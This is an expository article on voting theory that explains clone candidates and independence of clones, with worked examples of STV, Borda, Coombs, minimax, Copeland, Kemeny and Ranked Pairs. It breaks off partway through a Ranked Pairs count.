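# How the single transferable vote, Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method respond to clone candidates

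## What are clones, and how can they change who wins?

In voting theory, clones are candidates whom every voter ranks next to one another, with no other candidate in between. Voters may disagree about which clone is better and how high to rank the group. Under many voting rules, adding or removing a clone can change who wins, even if no voter changes their mind about any candidate. A few rules resist this. The best known are the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates one at a time and transfers their ballots to the voters' next choices, and Ranked Pairs and the Schulze method, which both compare candidates head-to-head.

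Tideman (1987) introduced the subject in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* with an election from his own childhood. When he was twelve, he and a girl named Michelle were nominated for class treasurer. He then nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko explain in *Cloning in Elections* (2014) that he expected the two friends to appeal to the same classmates and split their votes. Tideman won with 13 votes, while Michelle received 12 and Charlotte 11.

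The tally records only first choices, so it can't confirm that this is what happened. Charlotte's eleven voters might have voted for Nicolaus if she hadn't stood. To say that Michelle lost because Charlotte stood, we would need to know the second choices of Charlotte's voters.

### Rankings, majorities and cycles

A ranked ballot supplies that information. Each voter lists the candidates from best to worst, and the full list of the voters' rankings is the profile. Tideman fills in the missing places for the class election by supposing that Michelle's voters put Charlotte second and that everybody else put Michelle second. The profile is then:

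- 13 voters: Nicolaus, Michelle, Charlotte
- 12 voters: Michelle, Charlotte, Nicolaus
- 11 voters: Charlotte, Michelle, Nicolaus

The class used plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places and ignores the rest of each ballot. Most of the rules relevant here also use the lower rankings, often through head-to-head comparisons. The margin of x over y is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x. Michelle ranks above Nicolaus on 23 ballots and below him on 13, a margin of 10. Her margin over Charlotte is 25 minus 11, or 14. A candidate who beats every other candidate head to head is a Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century French theorist the Marquis de Condorcet. Michelle is the Condorcet winner on these ballots, but she loses under plurality.

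Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with three voters, whose rankings are a b c, b c a, and c a b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. These majority preferences form a cycle, called a majority cycle, even though no individual voter's ranking does. Whichever candidate a rule elects here, two of the three voters prefer the same other candidate to the winner.

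### What counts as a clone set

By Tideman's definition, a clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members of the group or tied with one of them. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, put the same thing in symbols. Let A be the set of all candidates and K a subset of it with 2 ≤ |K| < |A|. Then K is a clone set if, for every voter, every two members x and y of K, and every outsider z:

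- the voter ranks z strictly above x or strictly below x, and
- the voter ranks x above z exactly when the voter ranks y above z.

The first line matters only where ballots allow ties. Under it, x and y are not clones of each other if any voter ranks x first and ties y with z for second. Two clones may tie with each other. The limits on size exclude a single candidate and the full field, which would otherwise count as clone sets in every profile, because a single candidate has no partner for an outsider to separate it from and the full field has no outsiders.

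A profile of twelve voters from Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, shows the definition at work:

| Place | 3 voters | 2 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | a1 | a2 | b | c |
| 2nd | a2 | a1 | c | a2 |
| 3rd | b | b | a2 | a1 |
| 4th | c | c | a1 | b |

Candidates a1 and a2 are neighbours in every column, so they form a clone set. Candidates b and c are neighbours in the first three columns, but the last three voters put them at opposite ends of the ballot, so they are not a clone set. No other group qualifies.

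Nine of the twelve voters prefer a2 to a1. Five voters rank the pair at the top, and four rank it at the bottom. But the two clones have the same record against every other candidate. The eight voters who rank a1 above b also rank a2 above b, so each clone beats b by a margin of 4. By the same reasoning, each loses to c by 2. Since b beats c by 6, this profile also contains a majority cycle, in which both clones beat b, b beats c, and c beats both clones.

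Clones are defined only by how voters rank them, so rivals can be clones and candidates from the same party may not be. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, examined 1,070 profiles from local elections in Scotland, where parties often put up several candidates for the same council seats. Even counting only the ballots that ranked every candidate, no profile contained a pair of clones. By contrast, 22 of the 48 profiles from figure skating competitions did, although the skaters were rivals. The size of the electorate explains much of the difference. A skating panel had seven to nine judges, whereas the Scottish profiles had as many as 2,905 complete ballots, and a single ballot that ranks another candidate between members of a clone set breaks up the set.

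The strict definition of clones also matters in the most famous American case of a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changes the winner. In Florida in 2000, George W. Bush received 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. In *Split Cycle*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) imagine ranked ballots on which all of Bush's voters put Gore second, all of Gore's put Nader second and all of Nader's put Gore second. Gore and Nader are clones on those ballots, and Gore wins comfortably once Nader withdraws. But Holliday and Pacuit add that on real ranked ballots some voters would surely have put Bush between the two. Nader was therefore not strictly a clone of Gore, and near-clones raise problems of their own.

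### Independence of clones

A voting rule is independent of clones if the withdrawal of one clone leaves the result essentially as it was. To state this exactly, write P for the profile and f(P) for the set of winners under the rule f, which is a set because there may be ties. Write P∖x for the profile with x struck off every ballot and everyone else left in the same order. For every clone set K and every member x of K, two things must hold:

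1. Some member of K wins before x withdraws if and only if some remaining member of K wins afterwards. In symbols, K ∩ f(P) ≠ ∅ ⇔ (K∖{x}) ∩ f(P∖x) ≠ ∅.
2. Each outsider z wins before x withdraws if and only if z wins afterwards. In symbols, z ∈ f(P) ⇔ z ∈ f(P∖x).

Neither condition makes the other redundant. Suppose a clone's withdrawal moved the victory from one outsider to another. No clone wins in either case, so the first condition holds, and only the second catches the fault. Or suppose a clone and an outsider tie for first place, and after another clone withdraws the outsider wins alone. The outsiders' fortunes are unchanged, so the second condition holds, but the clones have lost their share of the tie and the first condition fails. (If a rule never produces ties, the second condition does imply the first.)

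Both conditions are "if and only if" statements, so they apply to adding clones as well as removing them. Elkind and colleagues describe adding clones as replacing a candidate c with a block of new candidates, each ranked above or below every candidate outside the block exactly as c was. Under a rule that is independent of clones, a block of ten has the same chance of producing the winner as c had alone. The two conditions don't restrict which of the ten wins, but a stronger requirement, composition consistency, does.

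### Clones that hurt and clones that help

Plurality fails both conditions in the twelve-voter election. With all four candidates standing, b wins with 4 first places, while a1 and c have 3 each and a2 has 2. If a2 withdraws, the two voters who ranked a2 first now have a1 first, so a1 wins with 5 first places to b's 4 and c's 3. The winner changes from b, who is not a clone, to a1, who is, although no voter's preferences have changed. If a1 withdraws instead, a2 wins with 5 first places. Delemazure calls this a mutual spoiler effect, because each clone would have won if the other had withdrawn.

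Something close to this happened in the 1934 election for governor of Oregon, which Berker and colleagues use as their opening example. Peter Zimmerman narrowly lost the Republican primary to Joe Dunne and then ran as an independent. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes to Zimmerman's 95,519 and Dunne's 86,923, although the two Republicans together had nearly 60 percent of the vote. As with the class treasurer, each ballot recorded only one choice, so nobody can know how close Zimmerman and Dunne were to being clones.

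Approval voting does not always prevent vote splitting. Each voter may approve as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Tideman grants that this spares voters a choice between effectively identical candidates, but Michelle's and Charlotte's supporters may not have found them identical. If every pupil had approved only their first choice, the count would again have been 13 to 12 to 11.

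Under other rules clones are an advantage. The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked lower on each ballot, and the highest total wins. Take five voters and two candidates, with three voters ranking a above b and two ranking b above a. Candidate a wins by 3 points to 2. Now add a clone, b', whom every voter places immediately below b:

| | a | b | b' |
|---|---|---|---|
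| 3 voters: a b b' | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 voters: b b' a | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Now b wins by 7 points to 6, even though three of the five voters still prefer a. Each of b's two supporters now counts double, because b' sits between b and a on their ballots and puts b two places ahead. Voters who prefer a still rank a only one place above b. With nine clones ranked directly below b on every ballot, b would win even if only one voter in ten preferred b to a, because b would lead a by 10 points on that voter's ballot and trail by 1 point on each of the other nine.

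The trick depends on the order within the pair. If a's three supporters had voted a b' b instead, the totals would have been a 6, b' 5 and b 4, and a would have won. A campaign that wants to exploit the Borda count therefore needs a clone whom even its opponents rank just below the original.

The five-voter example is from Goto (2026), *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, which uses a different "clone" condition from the one here. In that paper, the set of winners must stay exactly the same when a new candidate is added next to the original in the rankings and a fixed share p of the voters rank the original higher. Plurality satisfies this condition at p = 1 because a newcomer whom everybody ranks below the original takes no first places.

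Elkind and colleagues give a commercial example of a helpful clone. A website asks consumers to vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty percent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony. Everyone votes for Nikon, so Nikon wins. If Sony enters two similar models, the 60 percent vote for both, Nikon keeps only the other 40 percent, and a Sony wins.

Whether a clone helps or hurts thus depends on the rule, as the same twelve ballots show under the veto rule, which elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Candidate a2 has none and wins. Without a2, c has five last places, a1 has four and b has three, so b wins. The presence of a2 makes the a's lose under plurality but win under veto, because clones split the last places under veto, as Berker and colleagues note.

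### Why ask for independence?

Parties can avoid vote splitting by holding primaries or negotiating so that all but one of the similar candidates stand down. Tideman accepts that this works, but it prevents the electorate as a whole from choosing among those candidates. A rule that is independent of clones would remove vote splitting as a reason to reduce the number of candidates.

There is also a more theoretical argument, in which Zavist and Tideman picture candidates as points in an "attribute space", which might be a left-right line or have more dimensions. Voters rank candidates by how near they are. If all voters see two candidates at the same location, nobody will rank a third candidate between them, but candidates at different locations tend to get separated once there are enough voters. For example, three candidates might be evenly spaced on a line. A voter at the far left ranks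 them left, middle, right. A voter just to the left of the middle candidate ranks them middle, left, right, and one just to the right of the middle candidate ranks them middle, right, left. Each candidate comes between the other two on one of these ballots, so no pair stays together on every ballot.

When a group of candidates stays together on every ballot, the rankings are consistent with all its members standing at virtually the same spot. If they do, the number of candidates at a spot should not affect which spot wins, because an electorate that wants a candidate from there wants one whether two people stand there or five. Zavist and Tideman argue that this holds even when all voters rank two clones in the same order. If x deserves to win and everyone prefers x to its clone y, then y should win when x is unavailable.

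Inferring locations from rankings can be wrong, as they acknowledge. A group of candidates may stay together in the rankings merely because no voter happened to hold the preferences that would have split it, which is quite likely with only nine judges. A voting rule cannot distinguish the two cases from the rankings alone, so the criterion protects accidental clones along with real ones. This seems a minor drawback, since accidental clones become less likely as the electorate grows.

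One could go beyond clones and require that the winner stay the same when any losing candidate leaves, a condition that Delemazure lists as independence of losers. This kind of consistency seems sensible for an individual. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, give the example of a diner who lacks it, choosing apple pie over brownies but switching to brownies on learning that there is also chocolate mousse. They split this consistency into two parts. Contraction consistency means that if one chooses an option from a list, one also chooses it from any shorter list that contains it. Expansion consistency means that if one chooses an option from each of two lists, one also chooses it from the two lists combined.

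Zavist and Tideman regard independence of clones as a weakened form of such consistency, and they accept the weaker form because of majority cycles. The three-voter example shows why. Suppose a rule follows the majority whenever only two candidates stand, as any ordinary rule does, and chooses a from the full list of a, b and c. If b leaves, contraction requires that a still be chosen, but two of the three voters prefer c, so the rule chooses c. Choosing b fails in the same way when c leaves, and choosing c fails when a leaves. Declaring a three-way tie fails too, because the same objection applies to every candidate in the tie. According to Brandt and Harrenstein, expansion consistency is easier to satisfy, but even much weaker versions of contraction lead to impossibility results similar to the one that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951.

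The full form may not be desirable even if it were attainable. Holliday and Pacuit consider a cycle in which a beats c by one vote, b beats a by more, and c beats b by more still. They think c should win because, although every candidate loses to someone, c's defeat is the narrowest. If b had never stood, a would have beaten c and should have won. Both verdicts look right, yet b's withdrawal changes the winner from c to a. Although b was a loser, the ballots showed that a majority preferred b to a, which was a reason against electing a.

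Removing a clone loses much less information. If x and y are clones and x leaves, y still has the same comparison with each outsider that x had. Only the comparisons between x and the other clones are lost, and they have no bearing on whether the group should beat the outsiders. We can therefore require a voting method to be independent of clones even in a majority cycle, although we can't require it to be independent of losers in general.

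Few rules met even this weaker demand. Tideman examined thirteen and thought the failure quite serious for plurality, because clones split the vote, and for the Borda count, because it makes nominating clones a winning strategy. Minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, failed only with sets of three or more clones. The two rules that passed were the alternative vote, which is the single-winner form of the single transferable vote, and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz's GOCHA rule, which declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top and so leaves the hard cases undecided.

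## How does elimination in the single transferable vote absorb clones?

The single transferable vote (STV) protects clones by transferring votes. When a clone is eliminated, its ballots move to the other clones, so the last remaining clone collects every vote that the group attracted. Australia has elected its House of Representatives by STV since 1918, and Ireland uses it to choose its president (Delemazure and Peters, 2024, *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*).

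### The count, step by step

1. Put each ballot in the pile of the candidate it ranks highest among those still standing.
2. If only one candidate is standing, that candidate wins.
3. Otherwise, eliminate the candidate with the smallest pile and go back to step 1.

The count that Tideman describes stops as soon as one candidate's pile holds more than half of the ballots. Continuing until only one candidate remained would give the same winner, because a pile that large can never be the smallest and candidates keep all their ballots until they are eliminated.

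In the twelve-voter election, the piles develop as follows:

| Round | a1 | a2 | b | c | Goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | a2 |
| 2 | 5 | – | 4 | 3 | c |
| 3 | 8 | – | 4 | – | b |

When a2 is eliminated, its two ballots transfer to a1, their next choice, raising a1's total from 3 to 5. When c is eliminated, its three ballots rank a2 next, but a2 is already out of the count, so they transfer to a1. Candidate a1 wins by 8 to 4.

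If a2 never stands, the count begins at what was round 2 and continues in the same way. If a1 never stands, a2 starts with 5 ballots against 4 for b and 3 for c, picks up c's three ballots, and wins by 8 to 4. Plurality elected b when both clones stood and a clone when only one did, whereas STV elects a clone in all three cases. (With both standing it picks a1, although nine of the twelve voters prefer a2.)

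### Why it always works

In Tideman's proof, an eliminated clone's ballots go to other clones as long as any remain. If a clone receives a ballot from an eliminated outsider, another clone would have received it if the first had not run. So once only one clone is left, the number of clones that entered does not affect which ballots it or any outsider holds.

This assumes that the same outsiders are still in the count at that point, which isn't obvious. Each of several clones has a smaller pile than a single clone would, and the count eliminates whoever has the smallest pile, so the number of clones might change which outsiders survive. Delemazure and Peters justify the assumption by comparing the piles directly.

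Leave aside ties for last place. Take a clone set K, choose one member x, and compare two counts. The full count includes every member of K, and the reduced count includes x but none of the other clones. Suppose the same outsiders are standing in both. Then:

- Every outsider has the same pile in both counts. An outsider z holds a ballot if the voter ranks z above everyone else still standing. A voter who ranks z above one clone ranks z above all of them, so it makes no difference how many clones are standing, as long as one is.
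- The pile of x in the reduced count is at least as large as any clone's pile in the full count. A ballot with any clone on top ranks all the clones above every standing outsider, so it goes to x when x is the only clone. If voters rank candidates strictly, x's pile is the sum of all the clones' piles.

The rest of the proof uses induction on the number of candidates to show that a clone wins the full count exactly when x wins the reduced count, and that each outsider wins the full count exactly when that outsider wins the reduced count. If there is only one clone, the two counts are identical. If there are no outsiders, a clone wins both counts. Together, these two cases prove the claim for every election with two candidates.

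Suppose the claim holds for m − 1 candidates, and take an election with m candidates, including at least two clones and one outsider. Either a clone or an outsider leaves the full count first.

Suppose a clone is eliminated. The full count continues with m − 1 candidates and one fewer clone, and the claim already holds for an election of that size. The reduced count is still the right comparison. If the eliminated clone was x, we can replace x with another clone in the reduced count, since all the clones have the same position relative to the outsiders and only the name changes.

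Suppose instead that an outsider z is eliminated first in the full count. Then z's pile is smaller than every other outsider's and every clone's. In the reduced count, the outsiders' piles are unchanged and x's pile is at least as large as any clone's was, so z is eliminated first there too. For example, if the piles are 5 for a1, 4 for a2, 6 for b and 3 for c, then c is eliminated. With a single a, the piles are 9, 6 and 3, and c is still eliminated. Removing z from both counts leaves m − 1 candidates in the full count, and the claim holds for that number.

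Independence of clones concerns the withdrawal of one clone at a time. The profiles before and after the withdrawal have the same reduced count, except perhaps for which clone remains, so the withdrawal cannot change the result except perhaps for which clone wins. By the same argument, the outsiders are eliminated in the same order in the full and reduced counts.

### Eliminating by last places

It would be natural to think that any rule of this kind, with eliminations and transfers, absorbs clones. The Coombs rule shows otherwise. It eliminates the candidate with the most last places instead of the one with the fewest first places. Tideman tests it on 48 voters:

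| Place | 9 voters | 8 voters | 15 voters | 16 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | v | w | x | y |
| 2nd | w | v | z | z |
| 3rd | x | x | y | v |
| 4th | y | z | w | w |
| 5th | z | y | v | x |

Here v and w are clones, and so are y and z. Candidate x has 16 last places, v has 15, z has 9 and y has 8, so x is eliminated. Then w has the most last places, with 16, and is eliminated. Now v is last on 31 ballots and is eliminated too, and y beats z by 25 to 23.

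If z withdraws, y gets z's nine last places and has 17, one more than x. Now y is eliminated first and x second, and v beats w. The clone's withdrawal has changed the winner from y to v, who is not one of the clones y and z.

The proof for STV fails for Coombs at the step where an outsider is eliminated. As before, an outsider's tally does not depend on the number of clones, and a lone clone's tally is at least as large as that of any clone in a group. But Coombs eliminates the candidate with the largest tally, because it counts last places. The outsider x has more last places than y or z separately but fewer than they have together, so x is eliminated when both clones stand and survives when only one does. With the same ballots, STV elects y whether or not z stands, and it elects z if y withdraws.

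### The only rule of its kind

STV is one of the runoff scoring rules, which decide whom to eliminate by awarding points for positions on the ballot. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2014) studies all such rules. Each has a list of scores (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ) for each number of candidates n, and a candidate gets s₁ points for each first place, s₂ for each second place, and so on. The rule eliminates the candidate with the lowest total, moves the candidates ranked below that one up a place on each ballot, and repeats. STV uses (1, 0, …, 0), Coombs uses (0, …, 0, −1), and Baldwin's rule uses the Borda scores (n−1, n−2, …, 0).

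They prove that STV is the only runoff scoring rule that is independent of clones, under some mild conditions. The proof begins with the middle positions on the ballot. If two neighbouring middle positions earn different scores, one can construct a profile in which two candidates, c and d, tie for the lowest score. Cloning a third candidate then moves c, but not d, from one of those positions to the other. Their totals now differ, so the cloning determines which of them is eliminated first.

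A small election under Baldwin's rule shows the effect. Two voters rank a b c, one ranks b c a, and one ranks c a b. The Borda scores are 5 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, so c is eliminated and a wins. Now replace a with clones a and a', with a ranked above a' on three of the four ballots. b and c each gain a point for every ballot that ranks them above the clones, which is one ballot for b and two for c. Both now have 5 points and tie for last. If b is eliminated, c can win.

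All middle positions must therefore earn the same score, which we can set at zero, so only first and last places can have nonzero scores. Neither score can be negative, because clones could divide a penalty for last places and outlast an outsider, as y and z did under Coombs, and a penalty for first places fails in a similar way. Freeman and colleagues thus reach four types of rule. One is STV, another rewards only last places, and the other two are mixtures that reward first and last places. The three alternatives to STV can keep a candidate whom every voter ranks last. We can exclude them by requiring only that when all voters submit the same ranking, the rule can return that ranking.

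The theorem uses a stronger condition than Tideman's criterion, which concerns only the winner. The theorem treats a rule's output as a complete ranking, in reverse order of elimination, and requires that cloning leave the whole ranking unchanged apart from the extra clones. Freeman and colleagues did not know whether some other runoff scoring rule might satisfy Tideman's weaker criterion.

Delemazure and Peters later proved a uniqueness result that concerns only winners, for elections with at least four candidates and ballots that allow ties. They add the requirement that if more than half the voters put the same candidate at the top, alone or tied, the winner must be at the top of at least one of those voters' ballots. The only elimination rule of this type that meets both requirements is one they call Approval-IRV, which counts a ballot in full for every candidate tied at its top. When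 nobody uses ties, Approval-IRV is the same as STV.

### Ballots that stop early

The proof needs every ballot to place all the clones on the same side of each outsider, which a ballot that ranks one clone and then stops does not do. *Reallocating Wasted Votes in Proportional Parliamentary Elections with Thresholds* (Delemazure, Freeman and colleagues, 2025) defines clones for incomplete ballots. It treats unranked options as worse than the ranked ones and leaves them uncompared with each other. Two options can therefore be clones only if every ballot lists both side by side or lists neither, because a ballot that lists only one places it above the unranked outsiders and leaves the other uncompared with them. The paper proves that, under this definition, an STV-like rule for choosing which parties enter a parliament is independent of clones.

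However, vote splitting can return when voters don't rank all the clones. In the earlier election for class treasurer, 13 voters chose Nicolaus, 12 ranked Michelle first and Charlotte second, and 11 ranked Charlotte first and Michelle second. With these complete ballots, Charlotte is eliminated and Michelle wins by 23 to 13. But if Charlotte's 11 voters list only her, their ballots transfer to no one when she is eliminated, and Nicolaus beats Michelle by 13 to 12. If Michelle had not stood, her 12 ballots would have gone to Charlotte, who would have won by 23 to 13. Michelle would have won if just two of Charlotte's voters had ranked her second.

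A ballot is exhausted when none of the candidates ranked on it remain. *Ballot Exhaustion in Multiwinner Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) lists the usual objections to exhaustion in single-winner elections, including that the winner may lack a majority of all the votes cast and that a different candidate might have won if voters with exhausted ballots had had a say in the last round. Nicolaus's win with 13 of 36 ballots illustrates both.

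Australia prevents this in elections to its House of Representatives by rejecting ballots that do not rank every candidate. In 2022, a fifth of Australian voters had to rank ten or more candidates, according to Delemazure and Peters. Most other places let voters rank as few candidates as they like, and some American ones allow only three to five ranks. A voter who supports four clones but has only three ranks must leave one out. *Ballot Length in Instant Runoff Voting* (2022) examined 168 elections and found that in a quarter of them the winner depended on how many candidates voters could rank. That figure covers every way shorter ballots can change the result, so it does not show how often clones lost votes.

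Ballots that allow ties raise a related problem if each vote is divided equally among the candidates tied at the top. An outsider that shares the top with two clones gets a third of a vote, but it gets half if one clone withdraws, so its total depends on the number of clones. In an example from Delemazure and Peters, an outsider rises from 3 points to 4.5 when a clone withdraws, which saves it from elimination and lets it win. Tideman's definition avoids this problem because a set of candidates doesn't count as clones if any voter ranks one of them equal to an outsider. Delemazure and Peters allow such ties as long as all the clones share them. Under their broader definition, Approval-IRV is still independent of clones, but the version that splits votes is not.

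### Filling several seats

When STV fills several seats, a candidate who reaches a quota of votes wins a seat, and any surplus passes to the next choices on that candidate's ballots. If nobody new reaches the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes is eliminated, as before. In *The Single Transferable Vote* (1995), Tideman describes the count as sorting voters into equal-sized groups, each with a suitable representative.

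The single-winner form of clone independence doesn't make sense when there are several seats, because a group of clones may deserve more than one. Suppose that 100 voters fill two seats with a quota of 34. Seventy of them put a1 and a2 in the top two places, in either order, and thirty put z first. The seventy have enough votes for two quotas, so both clones win. If a2 withdraws, a1 can fill only one seat, and z gets the other only because the group has no second candidate to fill it.

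Delemazure counts multi-seat STV among the clone-independent rules and mentions several variants of the criterion for such elections. STV also guarantees proportionality for solid coalitions. If a group of voters is large enough to fill k quotas, and all rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, at least k of those candidates win, or all of them if there are fewer than k. The voters need not agree on the order within the set, so they can divide their first places among any number of clones without losing seats. Brill and Peters (2023) quote Tideman's view that this property is what justifies calling STV a system of proportional representation.

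### The price of elimination

STV looks only at the top of each ballot when it decides who leaves, so it can discard a candidate whom most voters like but few rank first. Take nine voters and three candidates:

- 4 voters: l m r
- 2 voters: m r l
- 3 voters: r m l

Candidate m beats l by 5 votes to 4 and r by 6 to 3, so m is the Condorcet winner. But m has only two first places and is eliminated first. Both ballots pass to r, who beats l by 5 to 4. If l had not stood, m would have beaten r, so l is a spoiler. Independence of clones does not rule this out, because two voters rank r between l and m, which means l and m are not clones. The four voters who prefer l would have done better if two of them had put m first, because l would then have been eliminated and m would have won.

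Such failures seem uncommon in practice. *BallotRank* (2026) reports that 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States had a Condorcet winner, and discusses two in which STV elected another candidate. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) quotes a rate of 1.1 percent, which Graham-Squire and McCune found in an earlier set of American elections.

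Freeman and colleagues explain that Baldwin's rule is the only runoff scoring rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Baldwin's rule is not independent of clones, so no runoff scoring rule has both properties.

STV also lacks monotonicity, the property that moving the winner up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes that candidate lose. This example follows the pattern of one in *Monotonicity* (Woodall 1995). Eleven voters rank a b c, ten rank b c a, and nine rank c a b. Candidate c is eliminated, the nine ballots pass to a, and a beats b by 20 to 10. If two of the b c a voters instead vote a b c, the first places are 13 for a, 8 for b and 9 for c, so b is eliminated instead. Its eight ballots pass to c, who beats a by 17 to 13, so a loses because two voters moved a up to first place.

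The two extra votes hurt a indirectly. They came from b, so a's opponent in the last round was c, whom a could not beat, instead of b, whom a could. *The Australian Vote* (2025) identifies this change of finalist as the key to such cases. The ballots in the 2022 election for a school director in Oakland, California, made such a case possible. According to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023), the winner, Hutchinson, would have lost if 2,000 voters who ranked Resnick first and Hutchinson second had swapped the two.

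*A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) defends the method on this point. If supporters of a minor candidate should help choose between the two major ones, but supporters of a major candidate should not help choose between their rivals, then a minor candidate's supporters lose this influence when their candidate becomes a major one. In the example, c's nine voters decide between a and b when c is in last place, but not when c reaches the final. It is debatable whether that justifies a's defeat, since a lost after gaining support and nobody had moved c up. Freeman and colleagues cite a 1973 proof by John Smith that no runoff scoring rule is monotonic, so changing the scores would not help.

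## Why are pairwise comparisons not enough, and how does Ranked Pairs repair them?

STV can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, and it is not monotonic. Rules based on head-to-head margins can avoid both faults. All the clones in a set have the same margin against any given outsider, but this does not guarantee that a margin-based rule is independent of clones. The only margin-based rule that Tideman found to be independent of clones was GOCHA, which leaves cycles at the top undecided. He devised Ranked Pairs to resolve those cycles while remaining independent of clones.

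### What a clone adds to the margins

These are the margins in the twelve-voter election, with each entry giving the margin of the row candidate over the column candidate:

| | a1 | a2 | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | – | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| a2 | 6 | – | 4 | −2 |
| b | −4 | −4 | – | 6 |
| c | 2 | 2 | −6 | – |

Outside the top left corner, a1 and a2 have identical rows and identical columns. If a2 withdraws, its row and column disappear and the other numbers don't change. Adding a clone therefore copies an existing row and column, and the only new information is how the clones compare with one another, which is one margin for two clones and ten for five.

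A rule that uses pairwise comparisons can still fail if it counts clones separately. Copeland's rule elects the candidate with the most head-to-head victories. In the twelve-voter election, a2 beats a1 and b, while c beats a1 and a2, so a2 and c tie with two victories each. If a2 withdraws, the other three candidates have one victory each and b joins the tie. Because b is not a clone, this change shows that Copeland's rule is not independent of clones. Both a2 and c had led only because there were two clones, since a2 gained a victory by beating a1, and c gained an extra one by beating both.

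Adding up margins causes a similar problem. The mathematician John Kemeny proposed scoring every possible ranking of the candidates by adding the margins of the victories it respects and subtracting those of the victories it reverses. The candidate at the top of the highest-scoring ranking wins. (Condorcet seems to have had the same rule in mind.) In the 48-voter election on which the Coombs rule failed, each of the clones y and z beats each of the clones v and w by 14, each of v and w beats x by 18, and x beats each of y and z by 16. No ranking can respect all of these victories, so the best one reverses the group of victories with the smallest total:

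| Standing | y, z over v, w | v, w over x | x over y, z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 4 × 14 = 56 | 2 × 18 = 36 | 2 × 16 = 32 | y |
| Without w | 2 × 14 = 28 | 18 | 2 × 16 = 32 | x |
| Without w and z | 14 | 18 | 16 | v |

The number of clones thus decides which of three unlike candidates wins, although no margin has changed.

### How minimax elects the candidate who loses to everyone

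Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, so it does not have this problem with copies. If an outsider loses to one clone by 4, it loses to all of them by 4, and its worst defeat is the same however many clones there are. Adding clones can change the result only through the margins between the clones themselves.

With two clones they do no harm. At least one of the pair beats or ties the other, so its worst defeat is the same as if it had stood alone. But three clones can form a cycle, and then each of them loses to another clone. Tideman's Example 4 has 27 voters and three clones, w, x and y:

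| Place | 6 voters | 5 voters | 4 voters | 5 voters | 4 voters | 3 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | w | x | y | z | z | z |
| 2nd | x | y | w | w | x | y |
| 3rd | y | w | x | x | y | w |
| 4th | z | z | z | y | w | x |

Fifteen voters put z last and twelve put z first, so z loses to each clone by 3. The clones' contests with one another are more lopsided:

| | w | x | y | z | Worst defeat |
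|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | – | 9 | −5 | 3 | 5 |
| x | −9 | – | 13 | 3 | 9 |
| y | 5 | −13 | – | 3 | 13 |
| z | −3 | −3 | −3 | – | 3 |

Minimax elects z, who loses to every other candidate, because z's defeats are all narrow. The clones w, x and y lose only because all three stand. If w withdraws, x beats both remaining candidates and wins. If x withdraws, y wins, and if y withdraws, w wins.

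Barring candidates like z from winning is not enough. Tideman tried restricting minimax to the candidates whom GOCHA selects, which rules out z in Example 4 and makes w the winner, but he then found another election in which this fails. Its clones v, w and x again form a cycle, in which v beats w by 9, w beats x by 11 and x beats v by 7. Each clone beats y by 3, y beats z by 5, and z beats each clone by 1. Every candidate is in a cycle at the top, so GOCHA excludes nobody, and minimax elects y, whose worst defeat is by 3. If v withdraws, w wins because its only defeat is by one vote.

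He concluded that the size of the defeats among clones must not affect whether a clone or an outsider wins. The clones in this election lose heavily only to one another, which is no reason to prefer y to all of them.

A more direct repair would be to look for clones first, hold a contest among them, and let only the winner face the outsiders. In Example 4, minimax would choose w from the three clones, and w would then beat z. But suppose one of the six voters who ranked w x y z votes w x z y instead. No clones remain, so ordinary minimax applies to all four candidates and elects z, who still loses to each of the others. A single ballot like this would have the same effect even in an electorate a million times larger. Tideman rejected rules of this kind because of the "ragged edges" between cases where the search finds clones and cases where it doesn't.

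He did not think minimax's failure was very serious. In the cases he knew, it required a cycle among clones and either a larger cycle around it or a victory over an outsider that was smaller than any victory within the clones' cycle. He guessed that such elections were extremely unlikely, and suggested that for most electorates the simplicity of minimax might be worth more than full independence of clones. His guess was a judgement, not an estimate from data. Parties could also make such elections more common by nominating more clones.

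### Ranked Pairs, step by step

Ranked Pairs goes through the head-to-head victories in order of size:

1. Work out the margin for every pair of candidates.
2. List the victories from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. Go down the list and accept each victory, unless it would complete a cycle with victories already accepted. In that case, skip it.
4. Elect the candidate who has no accepted defeat.

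The rule always accepts the first two victories on the list, because a cycle needs at least three. By the end, the accepted victories determine a complete ranking. If the rule accepts x's victory over y, x ranks above y. If the rule skips it, the victories already accepted must form a chain from y to x, so y ranks above x.

In Example 4, the count goes as follows:

| Victory | Margin | Decision |
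|---|---|---|
| x over y | 13 | Accept |
| w over x | 9 | Accept |
| y over w | 5 | Skip, because w is above x and x is above y |
| w, x and y over z | 3 each | Accept all three |
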